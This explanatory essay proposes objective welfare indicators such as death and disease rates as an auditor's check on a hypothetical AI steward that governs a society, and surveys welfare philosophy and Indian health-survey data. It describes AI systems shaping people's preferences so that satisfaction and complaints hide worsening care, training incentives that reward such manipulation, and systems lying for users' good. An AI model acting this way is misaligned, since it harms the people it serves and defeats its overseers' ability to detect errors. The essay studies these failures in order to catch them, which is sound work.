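# Objective welfare indicators as a check on a governing AI that shapes human preferences

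## How a governing AI could hide its mistakes by changing what people want

An AI steward is an AI system that people entrust with governing a society, or its main institutions, for their own benefit. It might set budgets, assign housing and hospital beds, write regulations and answer most of the letters citizens now send to officials. No society has appointed one. Researchers in AI safety, economics and philosophy study the idea partly because a steward could fail in a way that citizens would find hard to notice. It could be slightly wrong about what is good for them and, over the years, change what they want, so hardly anyone complains. Death rates, disease, nutrition and similar indicators could help reveal this kind of failure, because observers can record them regardless of what people have come to expect.

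### Stewards and value errors

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that humanity should eventually pass most high-stakes decisions to AI systems, which could become more virtuous, cleverer and faster than human rulers. The essay compares this to electing representatives, who also decide on other people's behalf. Bentham's Bulldog would first require strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, stable desires, and a record of good decisions in smaller jobs such as running a company. The systems should also hold some moral views that people do not share, and change their values when they meet a good argument. This makes errors harder to spot, because even a good governing AI will sometimes disagree with the public, so disagreement alone does not prove that it is wrong.

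A value error is a difference between what the steward pursues and what is actually good for the people it governs. A steward with a value error may still predict the results of its policies perfectly and bring about exactly what it intends. Even a small value error can do harm. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of superintelligent systems, warns that a small bias towards efficiency over dignity, or surveillance over autonomy, can corrode democratic norms.

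The usual way to find such an error is to ask the people who live with it, through surveys, elections, ratings and complaints. These are subjective measures, meaning they draw on people's own reports, ratings, votes or choices. There are good reasons to rely on them, since people know things about their own lives that officials can't see, and a government that stops listening to them will soon serve someone else's interests.

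AI developers rely on the same kind of signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the first model towards answers people would probably choose. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes RLHF as still the dominant approach to alignment, the work of making AI systems behave according to human preferences and values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that the raters usually judge something narrow, such as how well an answer follows an instruction, and that these judgements are a poor guide to what is good for a person in the long term. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that raters also reward whatever feels right at the time, even though they say they want accuracy.

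### How satisfaction can rise while conditions get worse

Preference shaping means changing what people want, on purpose or as a side effect, rather than giving them what they already want. It is common. Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect evidence from psychology and economics in *Constructive Alignment* that people form many of their preferences while choosing and acting. After a choice, for instance, people tend to value the option they took more and the one they rejected less. They also favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes it by its survival rate than by its death rate, even though the odds are the same. Schools and public health campaigns shape preferences deliberately, often for good reasons. A governing AI that ran the schools, the clinics and the public information service could hardly avoid doing the same, so a simple ban on preference shaping would not work.

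In an invented case, an AI steward runs a province and gives slightly too little weight to the health and comfort of people over eighty. At the start, frail residents receive eight home-care visits a week, and most people think ten would be right. The steward cuts the visits because, by its own weighting, the money does more good elsewhere. It also writes the leaflets, trains the carers and answers families' questions, always treating weight loss and long days in bed as a normal part of old age. It can do all this without lying. Younger families, who never knew the earlier standard of care, assume that the care they see is normal.

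Suppose that people's satisfaction with their care starts at ten out of ten and drops by one point for each visit they expect but don't get. Suppose also that each of these missing visits leads to 200 complaints a year.

| | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly visits people expect | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Weekly visits they receive | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Satisfaction out of ten | 8 | 9 | 10 |
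| Complaints a year | 400 | 200 | 0 |
| Yearly deaths per 1,000 people over eighty | 90 | 98 | 110 |

Care has halved, but satisfaction is perfect. The survey measures only the gap between expectations and care, and expectations fell by six visits while care fell by four. Elections don't correct the error either, since no party gains by promising ten visits to voters who think four is plenty. Families compare each carer only with others working that year, so their ratings don't show the decline. Complaints stop because nobody feels wronged. In the year-five survey, the steward sees that satisfaction rose after the first cut, which looks like a reason to cut again, so the feedback that should have corrected the error makes it worse.

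The last row of the table is different because it is an objective indicator, a measure of a person's condition that an observer can take without asking for that person's opinion of it. A registrar, for example, can count deaths without asking anyone how they feel about the care. The distinction is not always this clear. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, an early statement of the general worry, contrasts improving people's reported life satisfaction with helping them live well, and reducing reported crime with preventing crime. Reported crime depends on victims choosing to come forward, even though it looks like a hard statistic. Christiano imagines automated law enforcement that reduces complaints by suppressing them and giving people a false sense of security. In the society he describes, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

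### The formal version of the problem

In the invented province, the steward lowers expectations more or less by accident. But *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows that common ways of training AI systems can reward them for changing people's preferences.

The standard model of such training is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. The AI looks for the policy, or way of acting, with the highest expected total score. A single reward function represents what the person wants, and it never changes. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, written θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function. The probability rule now covers both the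 next state of the world and the next θ, and the AI's actions affect both. The same person can therefore score the same event differently at different times, and somebody has to decide which scores count.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each further exposure at +100. An AI that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each moment will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. They also prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions, whom the AI can move irreversibly from one to the other. If the long-run average score after the move is higher than the best available without it, an AI that maximises moment-by-moment scores will make the move provided it plans far enough ahead,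 and a governing AI would presumably plan over decades.

The mathematics gives no reason to treat the original Bob as the real one. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story about the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. A tutor who turns a reluctant pupil into a keen one could fit much the same pattern. Carroll and colleagues then compare eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences an AI can influence.

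| Definition of alignment | Whose scores count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The AI gains by moving people into states where they give higher scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation pays even more easily |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The AI can lock in early wants, or pursue them at the later person's expense |
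| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI cannot help people improve on that course, and some bad influence remains |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with any change to the natural course of their preferences ruled out | Doing nothing is often the only permitted policy |
| Myopic reward | The person at the next step only | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay, and the system is less capable |
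| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody must make that choice, and the AI may still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, none of whom may end up worse off than without the AI | Doing nothing may be the only policy that qualifies |

The initial-reward row is perhaps the least obvious. Derek, a character Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that optimizes for his initial preference makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he is miserable the whole time.

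All eight definitions either invite influence that people would have reason to reject or are too cautious to be of much use. The toy examples prove that each failure is possible but don't show how common it is. But the analysis assumes that the AI already knows every preference a person might come to have, so uncertainty about preferences doesn't cause these failures. The cautious definitions look especially unhelpful for a governing AI because, unlike a shopping assistant, it can't avoid a decision by declining to act. Doing nothing about elderly care, for example, is still a policy choice.

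Preferences can also become poorly suited to present conditions when nothing rewards the AI for changing them. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model people who each have a personal AI assistant. A person holds values V, which the assistant estimates from the past as M, and E stands for the values that would best suit present conditions. Experience draws the person towards E, while the assistant pulls them back towards M with strength α. The probability that the person keeps using the assistant is exp(−γ‖V − M‖²), where γ sets how strongly disagreement discourages use. This probability does not depend on E, so the person and assistant can keep agreeing while V and M both become less suited to actual conditions. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

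Suppose one person uses one assistant and conditions change at a steady speed v. The assistant updates its estimate at rate λ, and the person learns from experience at rate w. The gap between person and assistant then settles at v/λ, and the person's distance from E settles at (α + λ)v/(λw). With the paper's default values, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 triples the person's distance from E, from 40v to 120v. The gap between person and assistant stays at 10v, so the person has no more reason than before to distrust the assistant. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it hides part of the gap. The model has the same structure as the elderly-care case, but it is at best an analogy for lost welfare, because it takes E as given and uses fit with E as a proxy for happiness or social success.

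### Why a satisfied preference may not settle the matter

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) disputes an answer an economist might give, that the people of the province are satisfied and that satisfaction is the purpose of good government. Its objection applies to an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a large share of economically valuable mental work. Welfare economics often treats people's choices as evidence of what benefits them, which is reasonable while their wants arise independently of whoever serves them. But an AI system that persuades and personalises as it serves can become very good at satisfying wants "it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow".

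Ruan argues that satisfying an induced preference is not the same as flourishing, which involves commitments that a person holds with good information, endorses on reflection and remains free to revise. The families in the province do not meet the first condition, because nobody told them what eight visits a week used to do for a frail person. Ruan also denies that gains of one kind can always make up for losses of another, so more convenient entertainment would not excuse the destruction of basic health. As evidence, Ruan would compare people's own reports with health outcomes, administrative records and other data, without treating any one of them as the value itself. The argument is conceptual, with no formal model or original data, and someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants, however the want arose, could reject it at the outset.

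### The proposed check

The case for objective indicators as a check on a steward can be put in four steps.

1. A steward can shape the preferences of the people it governs, on purpose or as a side effect.
2. Some facts about how well a person's life is going do not depend on that person's preferences.
3. Observers can measure some of those facts without asking for the person's opinion.
4. Measuring them can therefore reveal value errors that shaped preferences hide.

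The second step is a philosophical claim, and much of its appeal comes from adaptive preferences, the wants of people who have adjusted to having little. The third step is practical and depends a good deal on who does the measuring, since a death register that the steward keeps is a weaker check than one that an independent body keeps.

The conclusion requires indicators that move when certain errors occur, but not a complete account of the good life. It also requires a baseline, the level an indicator would have had without the error. If the province's over-eighties were older on average in year ten than in year zero, some of the twenty extra deaths per thousand would have happened under any government. Even a clear excess over the baseline would not show which of the steward's values was wrong, though it would give auditors reason to look for a cause.

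The argument faces three main objections. First, an indicator tends to lose its value as a measure once someone uses it as a target (Goodhart's law), and a steward that knows which indicators its auditors track may start to target them. Second, people disagree about which indicators to include and how to weight them. Third, some grave errors, such as the slow loss of political freedom among healthy and well-fed people, might not change any of the indicators.

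## The philosophical case for judging welfare apart from preferences

The proposed check on a steward assumes that some facts about how well a person's life is going do not depend on what that person wants. Philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist. Their dispute is about welfare, or well-being, which means what is good for the person living the life, as distinct from what is morally good or beautiful.

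### Three theories of welfare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes three standard kinds of theory: hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. They differ on how well off people like Ada are. Ada is a hypothetical eighty-four-year-old in the province where the steward cut home care. She has lost weight and spends most of the day in bed, but she says in every survey that she is content.

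Hedonists think welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. The idea goes back to ancient Greece. Jeremy Bentham, one of its best-known modern defenders, measured a pleasure by its length and intensity. On this view, Ada is doing well if her days are mostly pleasant. Her bad health matters only because of the pain it causes, the pleasures it prevents and the years of life it takes from her. Many philosophers reject hedonism because of cases like Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people a lifetime of pleasant illusions.

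Desire theorists think a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Economists helped make this the dominant view, since they could observe and rank people's choices but could not easily compare their pleasures. In its simplest form, the theory implies that Ada lacks nothing, because she doesn't want more care than she gets.

One of the simple form's well-known problems closely resembles preference shaping. Derek Parfit imagined an addictive drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for another dose every morning. The drug is free and never runs out, so an addict would satisfy thousands of extra desires over a lifetime, but that hardly seems a reason to start taking it. Desire theorists can answer that people also have desires about their lives as a whole, such as not becoming an addict, and that these count for more. But a boy raised in a monastery might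 choose to stay only because he can't picture life as a cook or a gardener. Many desire theorists therefore appeal to informed desires, the ones a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts. On this view, Ada's welfare depends on whether she would want more visits if she knew what they used to do for people like her.

Objective-list theorists think that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. If health is on the list, Ada is missing something good despite being content. She could still be doing fairly well overall, because pleasure and friendship may be on the list too. Not every list includes health, which some philosophers regard as only a means to other goods.

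### People who have adjusted to having little

Much of the case against relying on preferences comes from adaptive preferences. The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term and illustrated it with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Martha Nussbaum explains in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that Elster uses the term narrowly. The fox must first have wanted the grapes, and his desire must change without his control or awareness. Elster treats desires that someone else has deliberately manipulated separately, so a steward that set out to lower people's expectations would not produce adaptive preferences in his sense. But he also contrasts adaptive preferences with autonomous ones, which a person has chosen or endorsed after reflection, and manipulated desires presumably aren't autonomous either.

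In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, the economist Amartya Sen (1987) describes a broader kind of adjustment, closer to what happened in the province. The paper examines how households divide food, medical care and work between men and women. Sen argues that deprived people may be used to inequality, unaware that things could change, or resigned to their fate. It then makes sense for them to enjoy small mercies and want only what seems possible, which spares them constant disappointment. Their deprivation therefore hardly shows in measures of happiness or satisfied desire, although they are still underfed or overworked. Sen adds that the deprived often come to accept an unequal order as legitimate, so a lack of protest is poor evidence that they are doing well.

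Sen prefers to look at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do or be, such as being well nourished or avoiding preventable disease. He argues that longevity, nutrition, health and education are better guides than pleasure or satisfaction, which social conditioning can alter, especially in poor economies. These measures are less informative where nearly everyone is well fed and lives to eighty. Sen also says that somebody still has to judge how much each capability matters, because capabilities have no common unit.

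Sen's paper gives an example of what death rates can show. In the 1980s India had about 93 women for every 100 men, while Africa had 102. He calculates that India would have had about 30 million more women with the African ratio and the same number of men. He can make this estimate without any woman reporting that her family neglected her, though it depends on Africa being a fair baseline for India.

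Nussbaum spoke to women in the desert area outside Mahabubnagar, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, who had been severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government, and protected their food from flies. They told Nussbaum that the biggest change in their lives was that they were cleaner now. The proposed check should work well in cases like this, since a nurse with a set of scales could have found the malnutrition before anyone complained.

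Jayamma, another of Nussbaum's examples, worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his wages on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. She didn't protest, because she thought that was how things were. Nussbaum's complaint is about unequal pay and treatment, not ill health, so death and disease rates might never reveal it, but a comparison of men's and women's wages would. Whether a check catches Jayamma's situation therefore depends on which indicators it includes.

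Nussbaum points out, against Elster, that adjusting our desires to our circumstances is not always bad. Children who want to fly like birds are better off giving up the idea, and she gave up hoping to become a great opera singer. She thinks we can explain why giving up on clean water is worse than giving up on opera only if we have a view about which goods people have a right to expect.

Nussbaum makes a similar point about correcting preferences without a view of what is good for people. The Self-Employed Women's Association, an Indian organisation, showed poor women videos of others like them working as health workers or film-makers, which gave them the confidence to try new things. But videos could also teach women to stay indoors or accept abuse, and Nussbaum doubts that a purely formal test could tell the good lessons from the bad. If she is right, the argument from adaptive preferences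 can't show on its own that health belongs on a list of what is good for people, because calling an adjustment harmful already assumes that the person has lost something important.

### Did the women want clean water all along?

H. E. Baber's *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) defends the view that people are better off when they get what they prefer. Baber thinks Nussbaum confuses preferences with cravings. On Baber's account, a preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another after thinking properly with all the relevant information. It need not involve any feeling, and people can be wrong about their own preferences. For example, the fox in the fable of the sour grapes preferred the grapes all along, since he would have jumped for them as soon as they came within reach.

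Baber gives the example of a dieter who no longer craves cheese and walks past the cheese counter out of habit. The dieter would still choose cheese if it weren't fattening, and so would be better off with a convincing low-calorie Stilton than with no craving. In the same way, Jayamma would rank a better job first, her present job without frustration second, and the same job with frustration last. She could not get the better job, so she sensibly avoided the frustration. The women near Mahabubnagar already preferred clean water before the programme, and they learned from it that they could get some.

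Baber also doubts that surveys reveal preferences. In Nigeria, the share of women who said a husband could be justified in beating his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. Baber suggests that many women who agree with such statements are describing the local rules, not saying how they would like to live, and that education makes them aware of other rules.

Nussbaum and Baber explain the change near Mahabubnagar differently, and we can't tell from the interviews which of them is right. Baber accuses Nussbaum of guessing what went on in Jayamma's mind, but Baber is also guessing when she says what the women would have chosen before the programme.

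The disagreement matters less for the proposed check than it might seem. If Ada would choose eight visits over four once she understood the difference, then on Baber's theory the steward has made her worse off, even if she says she is content. So the satisfaction survey would be a bad measure of her welfare even if welfare consists of satisfied preferences.

The theories have different implications when a preference really changes. Baber's example is a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm in which several employees held hostage in the vault became attached to their captors. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the Swedish prime minister to let her leave with the robbers. Baber accepts that the hostages' preferences changed, because they did not take the chance to escape. Suppose a steward changed Ada this thoroughly, so that she would choose four visits even with full information and eight on offer.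 Baber's theory would then give no reason to say that eight would be better for her now, but an objective-list theorist could still say so.

Baber thinks such changes are rare among deprived women. That may be true, but none of those women lived under a system that had spent decades running the schools, writing the health leaflets and answering everyone's questions.

### Paternalism, and goods that leave people cold

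Nussbaum takes seriously the common charge that questioning other people's preferences is paternalistic. She rejects the view that every existing preference deserves equal weight in politics, because it would mean that the Mahabubnagar women had no need of clean water until they asked for it. But she also rejects the opposite view, that people's desires are irrelevant to what is good for them. It matters to her that the women were happy with the changes and would not have gone back. She wants governments to secure capabilities without making people use them, so a person with enough food remains free to fast.

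A theory of welfare doesn't by itself justify interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that someone could believe that certain pursuits are better for people than others, whatever they want, and still oppose all paternalism. An objective list of goods can also include autonomy. Because judging welfare is separate from interfering, the charge of paternalism is weaker against an auditor than against a steward. An auditor who counts deaths doesn't force anyone to live differently, while a steward told to raise life expectancy might ban alcohol.

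A different objection is that something can be good for people only if they have a favourable attitude to it, or would have one if they were rational and informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the resonance constraint. Some philosophers therefore adopt hybrid theories, in which friendship or knowledge benefits people only when they enjoy or want it. A hybrid theory would be a weaker basis for checking a governing AI, because an AI that stopped people from caring about something could also stop it from being good for them.

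Massimo Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, tries to answer the objection without giving up the objective list. His paper also replies to the complaint that such lists are arbitrary. Reichlin argues that the goods on the list are all desirable, which means that they meet five conditions:

1. Most people want them most of the time.
2. Most people who have them welcome them, even if they didn't want them before.
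3. The satisfaction they give is lasting.
4. People who have failed to notice the benefit can learn to appreciate it.
5. People miss them deeply when they lose them.

The third condition excludes revenge, which many people want but find only briefly satisfying. Reichlin finds that six goods meet all five conditions: friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health. The inclusion of health depends heavily on the last condition, since healthy people rarely notice their health until they fall ill. He argues that wanting something is evidence that it is good but does not make it good. A person indifferent to friendship would probably come to value it after trying it, so friendship is less alien to them than it first appears. Reichlin admits that some people may never come to value it.

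This account is difficult to use against a steward because its conditions concern what most people want, enjoy and miss, which a steward could change. In the province, people no longer miss the visits they have lost. If the same happened with health, health might fail the conditions, which Reichlin describes as jointly necessary and sufficient for being desirable. He could reply that desirability rests on basic features of human nature, which a steward doesn't change by numbing people's responses. In practice, auditors could avoid the problem by basing their list on what people valued before the steward took over, or on what people value in places it doesn't govern.

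### Health as a part of welfare and as evidence of it

An objective list can be treated as an account of what welfare is or as evidence about it. If it is an account of welfare, losing health is in itself a loss of welfare. If it is evidence, it implies only that people who lose their health are usually worse off in whatever way matters, so a fall in the indicator suggests a loss of welfare but doesn't prove one. For example, if well-informed old people decided to spend their last months at home instead of in hospital, the death rate might rise slightly without anyone being worse off.

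The check needs only the second role, so it doesn't require everyone to accept an objective-list theory. Hedonists can accept it because illness usually hurts, and because dying early deprives people of the pleasures they would have had. But they have to assume the steward hasn't made up for these losses. The invented figures for the province show why this assumption matters. Suppose the satisfaction scores correctly measured how pleasant a year of life is, and the cuts caused the whole rise in deaths. If the yearly risk of death stays constant, dividing 1,000 by the yearly deaths per 1,000 gives the average number of years a resident over eighty has left.

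| | Year 0 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths per 1,000 people over eighty | 90 | 110 |
| Average years of life left | 11.1 | 9.1 |
| Pleasure per year, going by the satisfaction score | 8 | 10 |
| Total pleasure | 89 | 91 |

A hedonist who trusted the survey would conclude that the steward had made things slightly better, even though people were dying two years earlier. But if a year of life in year ten is really worth less than about 9.8, the total has fallen. The hedonist would therefore reach the opposite conclusion if they believed that hunger, sores and long days in bed make life even a little less pleasant than people report. If the steward really did make sick people feel wonderful, though, a hedonist would have to say that it had harmed them only by shortening their lives, and that enough pleasure could outweigh even that.

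Health appeals to informed-desire theorists as an indicator, since almost everyone who knows the relevant facts wants to be healthy and stay alive, if only because most other plans depend on it. Nussbaum thinks her list of central capabilities largely agrees with what informed desires would support. A few people have unusual informed desires, such as the wish to refuse a life-saving treatment on religious grounds. The death rate can still serve as a check if their numbers stay about the same, because they then affect the baseline and the later rate equally.

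Informed-desire theorists must also explain how health can benefit people who don't currently want it. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that giving people what they would want, but don't, can't count as satisfying their desires. Anyone who thinks it benefits those people anyway really holds an objective-list theory and is using informed desires to find out what belongs on the list. Baber answers that the person already has the preference, as a disposition. Either way, the check works only if the steward hasn't changed what people would want if they knew the facts.

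### Aligning AI with something other than preferences

Some AI researchers have used these arguments to question whether AI systems should simply satisfy preferences. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares six things an AI system could be aligned with: instructions, intentions, the preferences people reveal through their behaviour, informed preferences, interests and moral values. Gabriel objects to relying on revealed preferences because people sometimes want things that harm them, sometimes want to control or hurt others, and, as Sen argued, may want too little because they have had hard lives. An AI that learned from such preferences could entrench the discrimination that produced them. Informed preferences avoid some of these mistakes, but a person can know all the facts and still want to harm themselves or someone else.

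An AI aligned with a person's interests would do what is objectively best for that person. Gabriel's examples of such interests are health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. He argues that people disagree less about these goods than about what it is rational to want, and that an AI promoting them would not help people harm themselves.

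But Gabriel does not think interests are enough. Punishing an innocent person to prevent violence could be in a society's interest and still be wrong. An AI would also need to know how to weigh one person's interests against another's, and whether future people and animals count. He favours moral principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, and keeps avoiding harm to human interests as a rough limit on what AI may do. Most of his objections are to making interests an AI's complete goal. An auditor who uses health to look for mistakes doesn't have to settle every conflict between people first.

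Zhi-Xuan and colleagues borrow the term "preferentist" from Baber and apply it to the approach to alignment they reject. They agree that informed preferences help when people change their minds because they have learned something. But people also adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and their new preferences may be no better or worse informed than the old ones, in which case an AI can't decide which to follow based on information alone.

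Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role and negotiated by the people they affect. A good personal assistant, for example, would respect its user's values and let them develop without manipulating them. The proposal doesn't include a list of what is good for people. Applied to a steward, it would require standards for governing, and the timing of the agreement would matter a great deal. If people renegotiated the standards after ten years of falling expectations, they might approve the level of care that the steward had taught them to accept.

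The 2026 paper *Position* raises a similar worry about negotiated standards, which could endorse whatever harmful values the negotiators hold. It proposes a floor of objective goals that no local preference can override. Under this floor, an AI system should aim to be competent, meaning that it solves the user's problem, and must stay accurate, honest and within the law while doing so. These goals govern an AI's behavior and don't define what makes a human life go well. To the objection that the floor is a product of Western culture, *Position* replies that each part depends on something other than popular opinion, as accuracy depends on the facts.

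*Position* comes closest to supporting objective indicators when it advises judging AI systems by outcomes instead of approval. Medical advice should count as good if it improves health, whatever the patient thought of it at the time. But *Position* warns that a system trained only on outcomes might learn to lie for people's own good, for example by exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. The proposal therefore requires honesty even when a lie would lead to a good result. It also uses the user's own goals to decide which outcomes count. That is reasonable for a person asking for a business plan, but a steward may have shaped the goals of the people it serves, so somebody else would have to choose the outcomes used to judge it.

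## Population studies comparing what people report with their health and survival

If people adjust to having little, they should report less illness than medical and death records indicate. Researchers have looked for this gap since the 1940s, especially in India, where government surveys have asked about illness for decades and schooling and medical care vary widely between states. They have often found it, but its cause is less clear, and some comparisons suggest that people's own reports are more reliable than Sen feared.

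### Widows and widowers near Calcutta

In 1944, the year after a famine in Bengal, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed Singur, a village near Calcutta. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, describe this as the country's first public health survey. Sen (1992), in *Objectivity and Position*, recalls that many of the widowers surveyed, but hardly any of the widows, said they were in "indifferent health".

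Sen's lecture gives no percentages and refers readers to an appendix in his 1985 book *Commodities and Capabilities*. The figures usually quoted come from Nussbaum, who is excerpted in course notes from Pomona College and cites an essay Sen published in 1984. In her version, 45.6% of widowers called their health "ill" or "indifferent", against 2.5% of widows, and no widow chose "indifferent". Other writers who quote Sen report that 45.6% of widowers chose "indifferent" alone and 48.5% chose one word or the other. If their version is correct, about 3% of widowers and 2.5% of widows called themselves ill, and nearly all of the gap lies in "indifferent", a vaguer answer that requires people to compare their health with what they think is normal.

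This survey is weak evidence of adaptive preferences, though philosophers often cite it. Nussbaum contrasts the widows' answers with the poor health and nutrition of Indian widows in general. Neither her retelling nor Sen's lecture mentions a doctor examining the women in Singur.

The widows may also have been younger than the widowers. Jensen, in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*, mentions that Indian husbands are about six years older than their wives and that widowers remarry more often than widows. The men who stay widowed may therefore be the older and sicker ones, while many women lose their husbands in middle age. An age difference could explain part of the gap between 45.6% and zero, but hardly all of it. The survey also may not have recorded the widows' own opinions, since Srinivasan and colleagues point out that in Indian health surveys one member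 of a household may answer for another. A man describing his brother's widow could easily have left out complaints that she would have made herself.

A student mentioned in the Pomona notes suggested that the women might have had other priorities. This is not a good objection, because the interviewers did not ask what the women wanted. A mother is still ill even if she cares more, as she reasonably may, about feeding her children than about her own illness.

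Later data on widows are mixed. *Widowhood and poverty in rural India* finds no evidence, on standard measures, that widows are concentrated in poor households. But those measures divide a household's spending by its number of members, so they can't detect a widow who gets less than her share. The result also changes if living together saves people even a little money, because widows who live alone or with unmarried children then look poorer. The India Human Development Survey interviewed people in 2004–5 and checked seven years later who was still alive. Between the ages of 25 and 59, losing a spouse was associated with a slightly smaller increase in the risk of death for women than for men. These data can't show how healthy the widows of Singur were sixty years earlier, but they make it less certain than most retellings suggest that those widows had hidden ill health.

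### Kerala and Bihar

Sen's better-documented example, in the BMJ editorial *Health* (2002), compares Indian states. Kerala had the longest life expectancy in India, about 74 years, and nearly universal literacy among the young. People there also reported by far the most illness, even when compared with people of the same age in other states. People in Bihar, which had short lives and very poor schools and clinics, reported the least. Across the states, people reported more illness where they lived longer, with few exceptions. Christopher Murray and Lincoln Chen extended the comparison to the United States, where people reported most illnesses even more often than in Kerala. Judged by these reports alone, Bihar would be the healthiest of the three places and the United States the least healthy.

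Sen explains the pattern with what he calls positional objectivity. The moon looks small to anyone viewing it from Earth, so someone who says it looks small is not making a personal mistake. Similarly, people who grow up where disease is common and doctors are few may think treatable symptoms are a normal part of life. Because they all err in the same direction, interviewing more people in Bihar would not cancel out the errors.

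Sen adds that regular visits to a doctor make people healthier and more aware of what is wrong with them. A government that closed clinics could therefore expect more illness but fewer reports of it. In the invented province, the steward would then have another misleading sign that its cuts were working.

People in Kerala may also report so much illness for other reasons. People who live longer have more time to develop chronic diseases, and Srinivasan and colleagues cite a study of Kerala by Dilip (2002) in which the odds of reporting illness were about four times as high for people over sixty as for younger adults. Comparing people of the same age removes only some of this effect, because good hospitals also keep sick forty-year-olds alive. Dilip also found that the highest-spending people in Kerala were 41% more likely to report illness than the lowest-spending, and suggested that easier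 access to care might create artificial differences. *Emerging trends and patterns of self-reported morbidity in India* suggests that educated, health-conscious people probably report too much illness. If so, reported illness may be too high in Kerala as well as too low in Bihar.

The survey questions have also changed. Surveys in the 1950s counted observable signs of illness, such as spending at least 24 hours in bed or being unable to carry on normal activities. Later surveys counted any departure from a state of physical or mental well-being, which depends much more on the person's own standards. Srinivasan and colleagues find that reported illness stayed well above the national average in Kerala and well below it in Bihar from the 1950s to 2014, so the wording of one question can't explain the pattern.

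The most direct challenge to Sen comes from Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* They reasoned that if deprivation makes people less aware of illness, the least educated Indians should report the least of it. They tested this on three national surveys carried out between 1995 and 2004, and found the opposite. The odds of reporting any illness were about 1.5 times as high for people with no schooling as for the most educated, and the odds of reporting sickness in the previous fifteen days were about 2.5 times as high. Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the test on survey data from 2014, using different statistical methods, and also found that poorer and less educated people reported more illness.

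These results are evidence against the general claim that disadvantaged people fail to notice when they are ill. But they are compatible with Sen's comparison between states, as an example with two imaginary states shows.

| | Actually ill | Share of the ill who notice | Report being ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| State K, no schooling | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| State K, some schooling | 15% | 80% | 12% |
| State B, no schooling | 50% | 20% | 10% |
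| State B, some schooling | 25% | 20% | 5% |

Within each state, people without schooling are twice as likely as people with schooling to be ill and twice as likely to report illness, as Subramanian and colleagues would expect. But every group in state B has more illness than the same group in state K and reports less, as Sen would expect. Both patterns occur because awareness of illness depends on the state and not on schooling.

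Something like this may be true of India. In *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, Chen and Mahal used the 1995–96 survey of about 34,000 people aged sixty and over to compare how people rated their overall health with more concrete facts, such as hospital stays, chronic diseases and whether they could count fingers held up ten feet away in daylight. The region where older women lived affected how they rated their health. Within a region, sex and education made little difference to how people rated the same condition. The regions were four large parts of the country, so these findings don't settle the case of Kerala and Bihar.

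The distinction matters because a steward would probably lower expectations across a whole province at once. An auditor who compared rich and poor residents might still find the expected difference in their reports and wrongly conclude that the survey was sound.

A stronger way to test self-reports is to examine the people who give them. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports of hypertension and lung disease with their diagnostic test results. People substantially underreported both diseases. Adaptation may not be the reason, since high blood pressure usually has no symptoms and people can't report it until someone measures it. But a blood pressure reading can detect the disease whether people have grown used to it or don't know they have it.

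### Missing women

Surveys are also limited, apart from any effect of expectations, because interviewers can question only the living. If a girl dies because her family took her brother to the doctor and not her, satisfaction surveys will leave her out, but her death will lower the ratio of women to men in the next census.

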